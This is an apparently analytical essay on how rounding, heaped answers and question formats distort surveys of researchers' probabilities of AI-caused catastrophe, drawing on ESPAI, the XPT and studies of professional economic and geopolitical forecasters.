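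During the interview, Karger tried the method on the host, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez revised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the answer as around 1 in 50,000, so the example raised the estimate at least fourteenfold and made it much more accurate. This is only one person's guess, but it shows that examples of rare events don't always lower estimates.

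Being able to reason about the two dangers together probably helped Rodriguez, since both kill a few people every year and allergies to stings are fairly common. There is no similar danger to compare extinction with. Karger proposes working up to it in stages, through questions whose base rates become less and less relevant. For example, one could ask for the chance that a random person will die from lightning in fifty years' time, when technology may have changed the risk. If an answer format improved accuracy at every stage, there would be some reason to trust it for extinction too, though that would still be a large extrapolation.

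The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. The precautionary principle holds that society should guard against serious dangers even when the evidence is uncertain. Morris mentions that some of its supporters argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. A reader of Morris's post objected that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, because they so rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%. The students' guesses about rare causes of death fit that objection, but the same habit in AI researchers would make 5% too high only if the true risk is tiny.

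As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the odds survey with experts or superforecasters, though Karger said it might. In October 2025, Grace still knew of only the one observation from the public sample.

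## Do experts and skilled forecasters round less than the public?

Most of the evidence on rounding and excess answers of 50% comes from households, patients and students, whereas ESPAI's respondents are published researchers who work with numbers. People who give probabilities as part of their job, such as the economists who send forecasts to central banks every quarter, are a closer comparison.

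### Professional economic forecasters

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for the chance that US output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. This question is much like ESPAI's single-probability questions. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, tabulated about 5,000 answers for each of the five quarters, collected between 1981 and 2019.

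The Bank of England's survey is closer to ESPAI's five-outcome question, because forecasters divide 100% among several ranges of inflation or economic growth. In *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty*, Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014) classified almost 18,000 of these percentages, leaving out zeros. The table compares both surveys with the 2006 Health and Retirement Study question about an economic depression, counting only people who answered it.

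| Percentage of answers that were ... | Multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public: depression within ten years | 83 | 15 | 1 |
| US economists: output falls this quarter | 56 | 30 | 15 |
| US economists: output falls in the same quarter next year | 52 | 36 | 12 |
| UK forecasters: ranges of inflation and growth | 34 | 31 | 35 |

The US economists gave numbers that were not multiples of five about ten times as often as the public did, but at least 85% of their answers were still multiples of five, even though many of them had answered the question dozens of times. They do seem to round more finely than the public. For the current quarter, they gave values such as 5, 15 and 25 about as often as values such as 10, 20 and 30, whereas the public gave multiples of ten nearly three times as often as the other multiples of five.

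The economists rarely answered 50. For the quarter a year ahead, 2.2% did so, compared with 24% of everyone asked the depression question. The two events differ, so it is fairer to compare 50 with nearby answers. The economists gave 40 in 3.0% of cases and 60 in 0.4%, so there is no obvious excess at 50. These economists study output for a living, so the result is consistent with the idea that people use 50 as a non-answer mainly when they know little about the subject.

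The answers still heap at low values, however. For the current quarter, 21% of the answers were 0, 17% were 5 and 14% were 10, which together is just over half. Professional forecasters can therefore produce three of the four heaps seen in surveys of AI catastrophe, all except the one at 50.

The same economists round much less when they forecast inflation or unemployment as a single figure. Clements found that 17% to 19% of those forecasts were multiples of half a percentage point, close to the 20% expected by chance if everyone used one decimal place. So economists who write 2.3% for inflation also write 10% for the chance of a fall in output, which suggests that the rounding has more to do with probabilities than with carelessness about numbers.

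One likely reason is that many economists calculate their inflation forecast but rely on judgment for the probabilities. *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys* (Glas and Hartmann, 2022) covers the US survey and a similar one run by the European Central Bank, both of which ask forecasters to divide 100% among ranges of outcomes. In the two surveys, 74% to 79% of the forecasts consisted mostly of multiples of five. When the European Central Bank asked its forecasters in 2008 how they arrived at their probabilities, 79% said they used judgment and the rest said they used a model or formula.

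The two shares are very similar, but the bank has not released individual replies, so outsiders cannot check whether the people who use judgment are the ones who round. Changes over time also suggest a link. Forecasters who did not round made up roughly 5% to 15% of the European panel in its early years and 30% to 45% by 2017, while reliance on judgment declined slightly between 2008 and a second special survey in 2013.

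Glas and Hartmann found that forecasters who round also consider fewer outcomes, typically giving a chance above zero to four ranges, while the others used about twice as many. At horizons of a year or more, the rounders' forecasts were also much too narrow for the size of their later errors. To test whether rounding itself was responsible, Glas and Hartmann rounded the other forecasters' probabilities to multiples of five. This reduced the variance, a measure of how widely a forecast spreads its probabilities, by only 7% to 11%, whereas the rounders' variance was about half that of the others. Most of the difference must therefore have another cause. Perhaps people who forecast by judgment don't think much about unusual outcomes, so a rounder's 0 for an extreme outcome may mean only that the person never considered it.

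Professionals also respond to the answer format, as students and clinicians do. In 2014 the organisers of the US survey halved the width of its inflation ranges. A forecaster whose view of inflation had not changed should then have needed about twice as many ranges, but the average number used rose only from four to five. As a result, the panel appeared to become much more certain about inflation.

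### The 2005 survey on pandemic flu

Economists soon learn whether output fell, and they have decades of past figures to study. A survey about H5N1, a strain of bird flu, is more like surveys on AI catastrophe because it asked about something that had never happened. In October 2005, before a meeting on pandemic flu, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) asked 19 medical experts and 17 experts in other fields for the probability that H5N1 would begin to spread efficiently between humans within three years.

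The median among the medical experts was about 15%. Fischhoff (2012), in *Communicating Uncertainty*, says most of them answered around 10% and a minority saw a higher chance. Both can be true because the median of 19 answers is the tenth. If many answers cluster near 10% and a sizeable group is well above that, the median can fall just above the cluster, at a value not very typical of either group.

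The other experts, who mostly knew about technology, gave higher probabilities. Fischhoff calls them "as smart a lay audience as one could imagine" and suggests that they saw how worried the medical experts were and assumed the probability must be high. But the medical experts had good reason to worry about a 10% chance, because they expected the virus to kill about 15% of the people it infected.

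Many ESPAI respondents may be in a similar position to the technology experts. They are intelligent and numerate, but few have studied the risk of extinction, and they have heard well-known colleagues express alarm. If they infer a probability from that alarm, their answers will overstate what the specialists believe. ESPAI's results don't show this pattern, though, since the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave slightly higher answers than the others. The flu survey also covered only 36 people at one meeting.

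The pandemic never came, but that doesn't show which group gave the better probability. As Fischhoff points out, a single outcome can refute only an answer of 0% or 100%. Testing any other probability takes many forecasts.

### How much accuracy does rounding cost?

The Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, collected enough forecasts for such a test. Its questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. About 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. The remaining 26% were not multiples of five, a higher share than among the US economists.

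Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, here the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 60% chance that a president will lose office scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The researchers then made the forecasts coarser by dividing the scale into equal bins and replacing every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated the scores again. With three bins, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. If a group's average score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the researchers recorded a loss of 25%. The table shows the average loss over all questions.

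| Group | Original score | Loss with 7 bins | Loss with 3 bins | Loss with 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

For most people, seven possible answers were nearly as good as a hundred. Superforecasters lost far more accuracy from rounding, so their finer distinctions were informative. The large percentages exaggerate the difference, however, because superforecasters often had scores close to zero before rounding. Suppose one of them gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen. The score is 0.0001, and rounding to the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, about 7%, raises it to 0.0051. That is 51 times the original score, but the forecast is still excellent. Rounding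 a 30% forecast would raise the score from 0.09 to about 0.128. That increase is seven times as large, but it counts as a loss of only 42%. On the median question, superforecasters lost 10% with seven bins rather than 40%.

Forecasts near zero matter most for AI surveys, and rounding them hurt superforecasters much more than forecasters as a whole. Friedman and colleagues looked separately at forecasts between 0% and 14%, which they rounded to about 7%. This worsened superforecasters' scores by 86% on average and by 32% on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, scores worsened by 3.4% on average but improved by 0.5% on the median question. Under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, the improvement on the median question was 7.5%. Ordinary forecasters seem to have given some events almost no chance and been wrong often enough that rounding to 7% did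 little harm.

In comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The published breakdown supports this for superforecasters but not for the other forecasters. It shows only that superforecasters' answers near zero contained more information than a flat 7%. It can't show whether they can tell 0.1% from 0.001%, because the Brier score is almost the same for both. The questions also closed an average of 76 days after the forecast, so the results may not apply to forecasts about the end of the century.

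Rounding to the nearest five or ten coarsens answers much less than sorting them into seven bins. When Clements simulated economists rounding some of their probabilities to the nearest ten, their Brier scores worsened by less than half a percent. In the real data, economists who rounded more (not counting zeros) had clearly worse scores, especially for the current quarter. The simulation implies that rounding caused little of this difference and that weaker forecasters tend to round more.

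Rounding that barely reduces forecasting accuracy can still badly distort a survey of beliefs. If someone believes 3% and writes 5%, the expected Brier score rises by only (0.05 − 0.03)² = 0.0004, but the reported probability is two thirds too high. ESPAI aims to report what researchers believe, so a small loss of accuracy from rounding in forecasting tournaments doesn't show that rounding has little effect on ESPAI's figures.

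### Tiny answers and exact zeros in the XPT

In the XPT, experienced forecasters spent months on the question of extinction. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, analysed 163 answers from superforecasters and experts about extinction caused by AI between 2023 and 2100. Seven were exactly 0. Grilo left these out and converted the rest into yearly risks. The median of the remaining 156 answers, converted back to the whole period, was 1%.

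The answers varied enormously around that median. About one in twenty of the non-zero answers was below 1 in a million, and about one in twenty was above 37%. The smallest was roughly 1 in 100 billion and the largest about 92%. Some of these forecasters were willing to write many zeros after the decimal point, which few people would do in a 15-minute survey. But despite their practice, they didn't arrive at similar numbers, and probably no one has grounds for distinguishing 1 in a billion from 1 in 100 billion.

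Superforecasters gave six of the seven exact zeros. They also gave all five zeros for extinction from any cause and eight of the ten for extinction through nuclear war. Grilo calls these answers unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low chance.

Skilled forecasters probably do round very small probabilities to 0, and habit may help to explain why. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the Good Judgment Project's data, where many questions were nearly settled by the time people answered. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.01% but writes 0 worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.00000001. Skilled forecasters can therefore get used to writing 0 for "too small to matter", which is misleading when the question is about how small the chance is.

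The zeros cause a problem for the geometric mean, which analysts often prefer to an ordinary average when answers differ by many factors of ten, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product. For 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the product is 0.1 × 1 × 10 = 1, so the geometric mean is 1%. The ordinary mean is 3.7%.

If the first person writes 0 instead of 0.1%, the product and the geometric mean are both 0, even if the other two people answer 90%. The table shows what happens when an analyst keeps that zero, drops it or replaces it with a very small number.

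| Treatment of the lowest answer | Answers used | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the zero | 0, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0 |
| Drop the zero | 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Replace it with 1 in a million | 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Replace it with 1 in a billion | 0.0000001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.01% |

Dropping the zero removes the most sceptical person and raises every summary statistic. Replacing it with a small number keeps that person in, but the geometric mean then depends on a number the analyst made up. The choice of number barely affects the mean and the median.

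Only seven of the 163 answers in the XPT were zeros, so the effect there is smaller, but it is still large. Without the zeros, the geometric mean of the yearly risks was 0.0055%, compared with a median of 0.013% and an ordinary mean of 0.12%. Counting each zero as the smallest probability that anyone else gave would lower the geometric mean to about 0.0023%, less than half as much, but would lower the ordinary mean by only about 4%. A geometric mean of extinction forecasts is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states how many people answered 0 and how those answers were handled.

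### Numeracy, practice and subject knowledge

Friedman and colleagues also examined which forecasters benefit from giving precise probabilities. For each forecaster, they looked for the smallest number of bins into which the forecasts could be rounded with no detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, about as fine as rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points, and other forecasters averaged far fewer. These averages are probably too low, because a small loss of accuracy is hard to detect in one person's forecasts.

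An hour of randomly assigned training in probability raised the number of bins by about 0.7, and working in a team raised it by about 0.4. People who answered more questions also had more bins, although this may be partly because their losses from rounding were easier to detect. Numeracy test scores and education made no difference. But the analysis compared people with equal overall accuracy, so it would miss any benefit that numeracy brings by making people more accurate in general.

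People who avoided multiples of ten did not have higher numbers either. In the Health and Retirement Study, better-educated people rounded less, but the tournament results suggest that someone who writes 7% doesn't necessarily know more than someone who writes 5% or 10%. Numeracy may make people more comfortable with unrounded numbers without making the extra digits informative.

Subject knowledge seems to have little effect on rounding. The economists knew their subject well but still gave mostly multiples of five, and the medical experts' answers clustered around 10%. Knowledge does seem to help people avoid using 50 to mean "I don't know", and in the flu survey, people who knew more tended to give lower probabilities.

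Having a way to calculate an answer probably reduces rounding more than any of these. Boero and colleagues noticed that a few forecasters' probabilities looked as if they came from a bell curve centred on their main forecast, with a width based on their past errors. A person who works this way gets numbers such as 6.7% without having to choose them. AI researchers have no past errors from which to calculate a chance of extinction, so their training in mathematics reduces their rounding less than one might expect. About one in eight of their answers will not be a multiple of five if they round like the US economists, and closer to one in eighty if they round like the public.

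## How far can round answers move the reported median?

If AI researchers round like professional economists, about seven in eight of their answers are multiples of five. Each of those answers, including ESPAI's median of 5%, then stands for a range of beliefs. Simple arithmetic gives the width of the median's range and the number of respondents whose beliefs would have to differ from their stated answers before the median changed.

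### Bounds on the median

Manski and Molinari's method replaces each answer with a rounding interval. The median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends are bounds on the median belief. Nobody's belief is below the lower end of their own interval, so the median belief can't be below the median lower end. By the same argument, it can't be above the median upper end. The table applies this method to five invented respondents.

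| Answer | Rounds to the nearest | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The median answer is 5%. The lower ends are already in order, and their median is 4.5%. The upper ends, in order, are 1.5%, 5.5%, 7.5%, 15% and 55%, so their median is 7.5%. The median belief is therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%. The two bounds come from different people, so an analyst can't find them by looking only at the person in the middle.

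If everyone rounds to the nearest five, a reported median of 5% means the median belief is between 2.5% and 7.5%. The same range applies to ESPAI, even though we don't know how each respondent rounds. At least half of the respondents answered 5% or more, and their beliefs are at least 2.5%, because a rounded 5 stands for at least 2.5%, a rounded 10 for at least 5% and a rounded 50 for at least 25%. At least half also answered 5% or less, so their beliefs are 7.5% or lower, except for the rare people who round to the nearest 25 or 50 and write 0 for a belief of 10%.

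Rounding can't turn a median belief of 0.01% into a reported median of 5%. At least half of the respondents would believe the probability was 0.01% or less, and they would all write 0 whether they rounded to the nearest 1%, 5% or 10%, so the reported median would be 0.

The ends of the range from 2.5% to 7.5% are extreme cases. On the 2023 five-outcome question, 42.2% of respondents gave "extremely bad" less than 5%, and another 19.8% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. Nearly all of the second group probably wrote 5. The middle respondent is 7.8 points into that group, or about two fifths of the way through it. If everyone rounded to the nearest five and the group's beliefs ran evenly from 2.5% to 7.5%, the median belief would be

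2.5 + (7.8 / 19.8) × 5 ≈ 4.5%.

Rounding therefore probably moved this median by less than a percentage point, although it could have moved it by 2.5.

These bounds assume that respondents have a definite belief to round. In the dementia study, nearly half had no single number to give, and many of their ranges were wide. If more than about one in seven of the researchers who answered 5% or more would, if asked, have given a range starting near 0, the median of the lower ends would drop below 2.5%, possibly to almost 0. That would mean these researchers' views are too vague to rule out a tiny risk, not that they believe the risk is tiny.

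### How the median can stay at 5% and then double

Rounding to the nearest five can create ties, but it never reverses the order of two answers. If everyone rounds this way, the reported median is the true median rounded to the nearest five. The true median could rise from 2.6% to 7.4% while the reported median stayed at 5%. A further rise to 7.6% would double the reported median to 10%.

A mixture of rounding habits can make the median jump further. Suppose most people in a population round to the nearest ten near the ends of the scale, as about half of Health and Retirement Study respondents do on questions about the economy. If everyone's belief rose from 4% to 6%, the median answer would jump from 0% to 10%. AI researchers have more varied beliefs and probably round more finely, so their median should be steadier.

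For example, Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of all ESPAI respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. The share was 54.4% among those with at least five years in their field, 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48.0% among those with at least twenty. It falls by about three points at each step, but the median falls below 5% only in the last group, where fewer than half answered 5% or more. Someone who saw only the medians might think that opinion changes suddenly after twenty years.

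### The same 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three published rounds of ESPAI, although the answers around it changed a good deal. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of respondents who put at least 50% on extremely bad outcomes tripled from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Such a change doesn't move the median if those people were already above 5%.

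In 2022, 48% of the 559 people who answered gave 10% or more. If about a dozen of the others had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have risen to 10%, and AI Impacts would have reported that it had doubled since 2016. By 2023 the share giving at least 10% had dropped to 38%, so more than 300 of the 2,704 respondents would have had to switch to raise the median to 10%.

The interpolation used above gives a rough estimate of how much the median belief changed while the reported median stayed at 5%. If about a fifth of respondents wrote 5 in 2022 as well, the middle respondent was near the top of that group, with a belief of about 7%. The median belief would then have fallen from about 7% to about 4.5% in a year. The 2022 survey covered authors at only two conferences, but in 2023 authors at those two had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the change in eligibility probably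 explains little of the drop.

The next table sets the results in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) beside those for 2023.

| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
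| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

Each median either stayed the same or moved by five points. The mean for extremely bad outcomes changed the most, but the median for those outcomes did not change. The mean for "on balance bad" rose by only one point, while its median rose by five, from 10 to 15. Means and medians can differ for other reasons, since changes among the highest answers also affect the mean. But a median that can only move in steps of five is a poor guide to changes from one year to the next.

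### Why the narrower question got 10%

In 2022 AI Impacts added two of the single-probability questions to ESPAI. The median was 5% for the general version and 10% for the loss-of-control version, although the narrower event can't be more probable. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be due to chance, since different people got the two questions, or to the representativeness heuristic, which can make a detailed story seem more likely than a general one.

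Grace (2022) notes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%", which makes the first explanation much easier to accept. Only 149 people answered the general question and 162 the narrower one. Suppose 48% of all AI researchers would answer 10% or more to either question, as 48% of respondents did on the five-outcome question that year, and nearly everyone else near the middle would answer 5%. Two random groups of these sizes would then have different medians about four times in ten.

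The groups were much larger in 2023, but the medians were again 5% and 10%. In the general version, 47% of respondents answered at least 10%, compared with 51% in the loss-of-control version. Because those shares are on opposite sides of 50%, a gap of four points was enough to double the median. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The difference between the means is harder to attribute to chance, so mentioning control probably did raise some answers, but the medians make the effect look much bigger than it was.

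Rounding intervals lead to the same conclusion. A reported median of 5% is consistent with a median belief between 2.5% and 7.5%, and a reported median of 10% is consistent with one between 5% and 15% if many people round to tens. A median belief of 6% would be consistent with both.

The same caution applies to other comparisons of medians in the survey. On the extinction questions, researchers who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Few people answer 9%, but a median of 9% can be the midpoint between answers of 8% and 10%. These groups may really differ, but when about half of a group answers at least 10%, a difference of a few percentage points in that share can move the median from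 5% to 10%, which looks like a doubling of the perceived risk.

### The 2% median in the 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower figure from the same period. In its 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 2% and the mean was 7%. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part.

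The 2019 median of 2% means that fewer than half of respondents to the question gave 5% or more. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 57.8% did. The share of people who gave at least 5% could therefore differ by as little as eight percentage points between the two surveys, even though the median was 2% in one and 5% in the other. The 2019 median fell between the clusters of answers at 0% and 5%, where a small change in opinion can move it a long way.

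Rounding also narrows the gap. At least half of the 2019 respondents answered 2% or less, but those who wrote 0 and round to the nearest ten could believe anything up to 5%. If there were enough of them, the median belief could have been as high as 5%. At least half also answered 2% or more, which implies a belief of at least 1.5%. The resulting range of 1.5% to 5% overlaps with ESPAI's 2.5% to 7.5%.

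The wording may matter more than either of these. AI Impacts warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so much of the data isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's. Zhang and colleagues also found that 11% of respondents gave the two good outcomes, out of five, a combined 100%, which they thought might show some overconfidence. The 2% is a reason to doubt that 5% is a fixed feature of researchers' opinion, but it isn't evidence that the typical researcher believes something far below 1%.

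### If some answers of 50% are not estimates

Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" are above the median, so removing them can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The size of the effect depends on how many there are, not on how far above the median they are.

Suppose that 1,000 people answer and 100 of them wrote 50 because they had no idea. If an analyst deletes those 100 answers, 900 remain, and the new median is the 450th from the bottom. That was the 45th percentile of the original answers, meaning the value 45% of the way up the ordered list. In general, if the analyst deletes a share *d* of all answers and every one of them is above the median, the new median is the old (1 − *d*)/2 quantile. (A quantile is a percentile written as a fraction, so the 0.45 quantile is the 45th percentile.)

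The effect is twice as large if the 100 people would have given very low answers after some thought, because their answers then move to the bottom of the list instead of leaving it. There are still 1,000 answers, and the 500th from the bottom used to be the 400th. The new median is the old 0.5 − *d* quantile, here the 40th percentile.

AI Impacts estimated how far the medians could fall if unworried researchers had quit the survey or skipped questions. In its worst case, the least worried 5% of people drop out before the end, and the least worried 5% of those who remain skip the second extinction question. The true medians would be roughly the current 47.5th percentile on the five-outcome question and the current 45th percentile on the single-probability questions combined. Both are still 5%. The estimate also applies to non-answers, because deleting surplus answers from the top of the list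 lowers the median just as adding missing answers at the bottom does.

The table shows how robust each 2023 median is to round answers. The figures in the first and last rows follow from the shares of respondents who answered below 5% and below 10%.

| 2023 question | Median | Share of top answers an analyst can delete before the median falls | Share an analyst can move to the bottom before it falls |
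|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes | 5% | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Single-probability versions combined | 5% | at least 10% | at least 5% |
| Loss-of-control version | 10% | about 2% | about 1% |

The first median is very secure. Only about one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 25% or more, so an analyst could delete all those answers, sincere or not, and the median would still be 5%. People with no idea may instead have written 20% for each of the five outcomes. If the analyst deleted those answers too, the median would fall only if the deletions removed more than 15.6% of respondents, or more than 420 people.

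For the combined single-probability questions, the change in the median depends on how many people wrote 50 without meaning it, which the published results don't include. If one in twenty did, the median stays at 5% even if all of them really consider the risk negligible. If one in ten did and all of them consider the risk negligible, the median drops to the 40th percentile of the reported answers. On the general version, that is probably between 1% and 5%, since the 25th percentile appears to be 1%.

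By contrast, deleting about 13 of the higher answers to the loss-of-control version would lower its median from 10%, most likely to 5%, because only 51% of its 661 respondents answered 10% or more. People tend to write 50 more often about events that feel beyond their control, so it would not be surprising if 13 of these respondents wrote 50 without meaning it as an estimate. Those answers could explain the contradiction between the narrower and the broader question.

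### Misleadingly narrow confidence intervals

Researchers often report a median with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the median might have differed if chance had put other people in the sample. A common way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples from the actual answers, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and calculates the median of each. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these medians.

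With heaped answers, the interval can shrink to a single point. On the 2023 five-outcome question, 42.2% of answers were below 5%. That share would have to reach 50% in a new draw for the median to fall under 5%, and the gap is about eight times the standard error. Almost every draw would therefore have a median of 5%, and the interval would run from 5% to 5%. Its zero width means that other samples of researchers would have the same heap in the middle, not that we know what the people in the heap believe.

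In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, one reader found the intervals for total extinction risk surprisingly narrow, given how much forecasters disagreed, because the upper ends were only two to five times the lower ends. Another replied that disagreement among the highest and lowest answers does not affect the interval for a median. Only the density of answers near the middle matters, and rounding probably creates a peak there.

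An approximate 95% interval for the median of *n* answers runs from the 0.5 − 0.98/√*n* quantile to the 0.5 + 0.98/√*n* quantile. With 2,704 answers, these are the 48th and 52nd percentiles, and both are answers of 5%. If the beliefs behind the 5% answers are spread evenly from 2.5% to 7.5%, the two percentiles correspond to beliefs of about 4.0% and 4.9%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, and it is about a fifth as wide as the range that rounding allows.

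Heaps of round answers can also widen the confidence interval around the median. For the 149 people who answered the general question in 2022, the interval would run from the 42nd to the 58th percentile of answers. If the ranked answers switched from 5% to 10% near the middle, as Grace believed, the interval would probably have been 5% to 10%, and a slightly different sample could have produced either figure as the median. In the XPT, according to Grace and colleagues, the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, with an interval from 0.49% to exactly 10%, so the upper end probably fell on a heap.

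### What would bring the median below 1%?

The median belief could be below 1% only if more than half of the researchers believed less than 1%, and rounding can't turn such a majority into the answers reported. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% wrote 5% or more. Even if everyone who wrote a smaller number really believed less than 1%, about 210 of the roughly 1,560 people who wrote 5% or more would also have to believe less than 1% to make a majority.

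That count is a minimum, and it assumes that every answer of 2%, 3% or 4% was an exaggeration. The general version gives a more realistic count. Only about a quarter of its respondents appear to have answered 1% or less, so at least another quarter would have to believe less than 1% but have answered with a higher number. Non-answers can't explain the difference either, since an analyst would have to delete the highest half or so of all answers to bring the median down to 1%.

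So the median would fall below 1% only if something lowered enough ordinary low answers, such as 2, 5 and 10, to put most researchers under 1%. The public's answers fell that far when the Forecasting Research Institute asked again in odds, with examples of rare events. If AI researchers reacted even partly like the public, their median could also drop below 1%, and no bound based on rounding would rule that out.

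## How far can these patterns move the average and the share of worried researchers?

High answers raise the mean far more than the median, and a small change in the threshold can change a tail share by many percentage points. The best-known tail shares from ESPAI use a threshold of 10%, which is also one of the most common answers.

### "At least 10%" and "more than 10%"

In the journal article on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues describe the same results in two ways. According to the abstract, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. According to a later section on the three single-probability questions, between 41% and 51% saw a "greater than 10% chance".

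The second wording must be a slip. On the loss-of-control version, 51.4% of the 661 respondents is 340 people. If all 340 had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%. It was exactly 10%, so some of the 340 must have answered 10%.

The slip was already in the preprint, and IFLScience quoted it. AI Impacts also wrote "over 10%" in a January 2024 social media post. DailyAI reproduced the post in an article that elsewhere uses the correct "at least". The 2025 paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* also uses the correct wording.

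The difference matters only if many people answered exactly 10. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can count how many did. The invented answers of 100 researchers below show how much the difference can matter.

| Answer (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

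| Threshold | Tail share |
|---|---|
| At least 5% | 68% |
| More than 5% | 48% |
| At least 7.5% | 48% |
| At least 10% | 46% |
| More than 10% | 28% |
| At least 12.5% | 28% |

Raising the threshold from just above 5% to exactly 10% removes only two people. Changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" removes 18.

Those 18 people are also the ones whose real beliefs could fall on either side of 10%. Depending on how they round, an answer of 10% could mean anything from 7.5% to 12.5%, or from 5% to 15%. The share who really believe the chance is at least 10% could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 46%, leaving aside the few people who round even more coarsely.

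Another "greater than 10%" figure in the journal article looks wrong for a different reason. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought about them little. Those two groups would then include about 1,000 people who answered above 10%. But only about 1,020 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, which leaves about 20 among the remaining 970. Those 970 had thought about the subject a moderate amount, and it is hard to believe that almost none of them were worried. The article also gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

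### Thresholds between heaps

An analyst can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a threshold that few people give as an answer. In the invented example, thresholds of 6%, 7% and 7.5% all give a tail share of 48%, whether the wording is "at least" or "more than".

Another advantage of a 7.5% threshold is that rounding to the nearest five never moves anyone across it, because beliefs just below 7.5% become 5% and beliefs just above it become 10%. Rounding to the nearest ten still can, because a belief of 6% becomes 10%. If half of the 18 people who answered 10% round to the nearest ten, the share who believe at least 7.5% is between 39% and 48%, a range half as wide as the one for a threshold of 10%.

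On ESPAI's five-outcome question, probably few people answered between 6% and 9%, so lowering the published threshold from 10% to 7.5% would barely change the 38% result. But the 38% is a better estimate of how many researchers believe the chance is above about 7.5% than of how many believe it is at least 10%.

The share of researchers counted as worried still depends heavily on which round number is used as the cutoff. On the same question, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10% and about 10% gave at least 25%. A journalist could accurately write either that most researchers see a real danger or that only about one in ten sees a large one.

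When a survey offers answer bins, its designers set the thresholds before anyone responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted ESPAI's general question but replaced the blank with bins. Before the event, the audience's median was in the 40–60% bin and the mean was 50.5%. Both edges of that bin are round numbers that people like to give. The paper lists the bins as one possible reason for the large gap from ESPAI's median of 5%, but the audience's choice to attend probably matters more.

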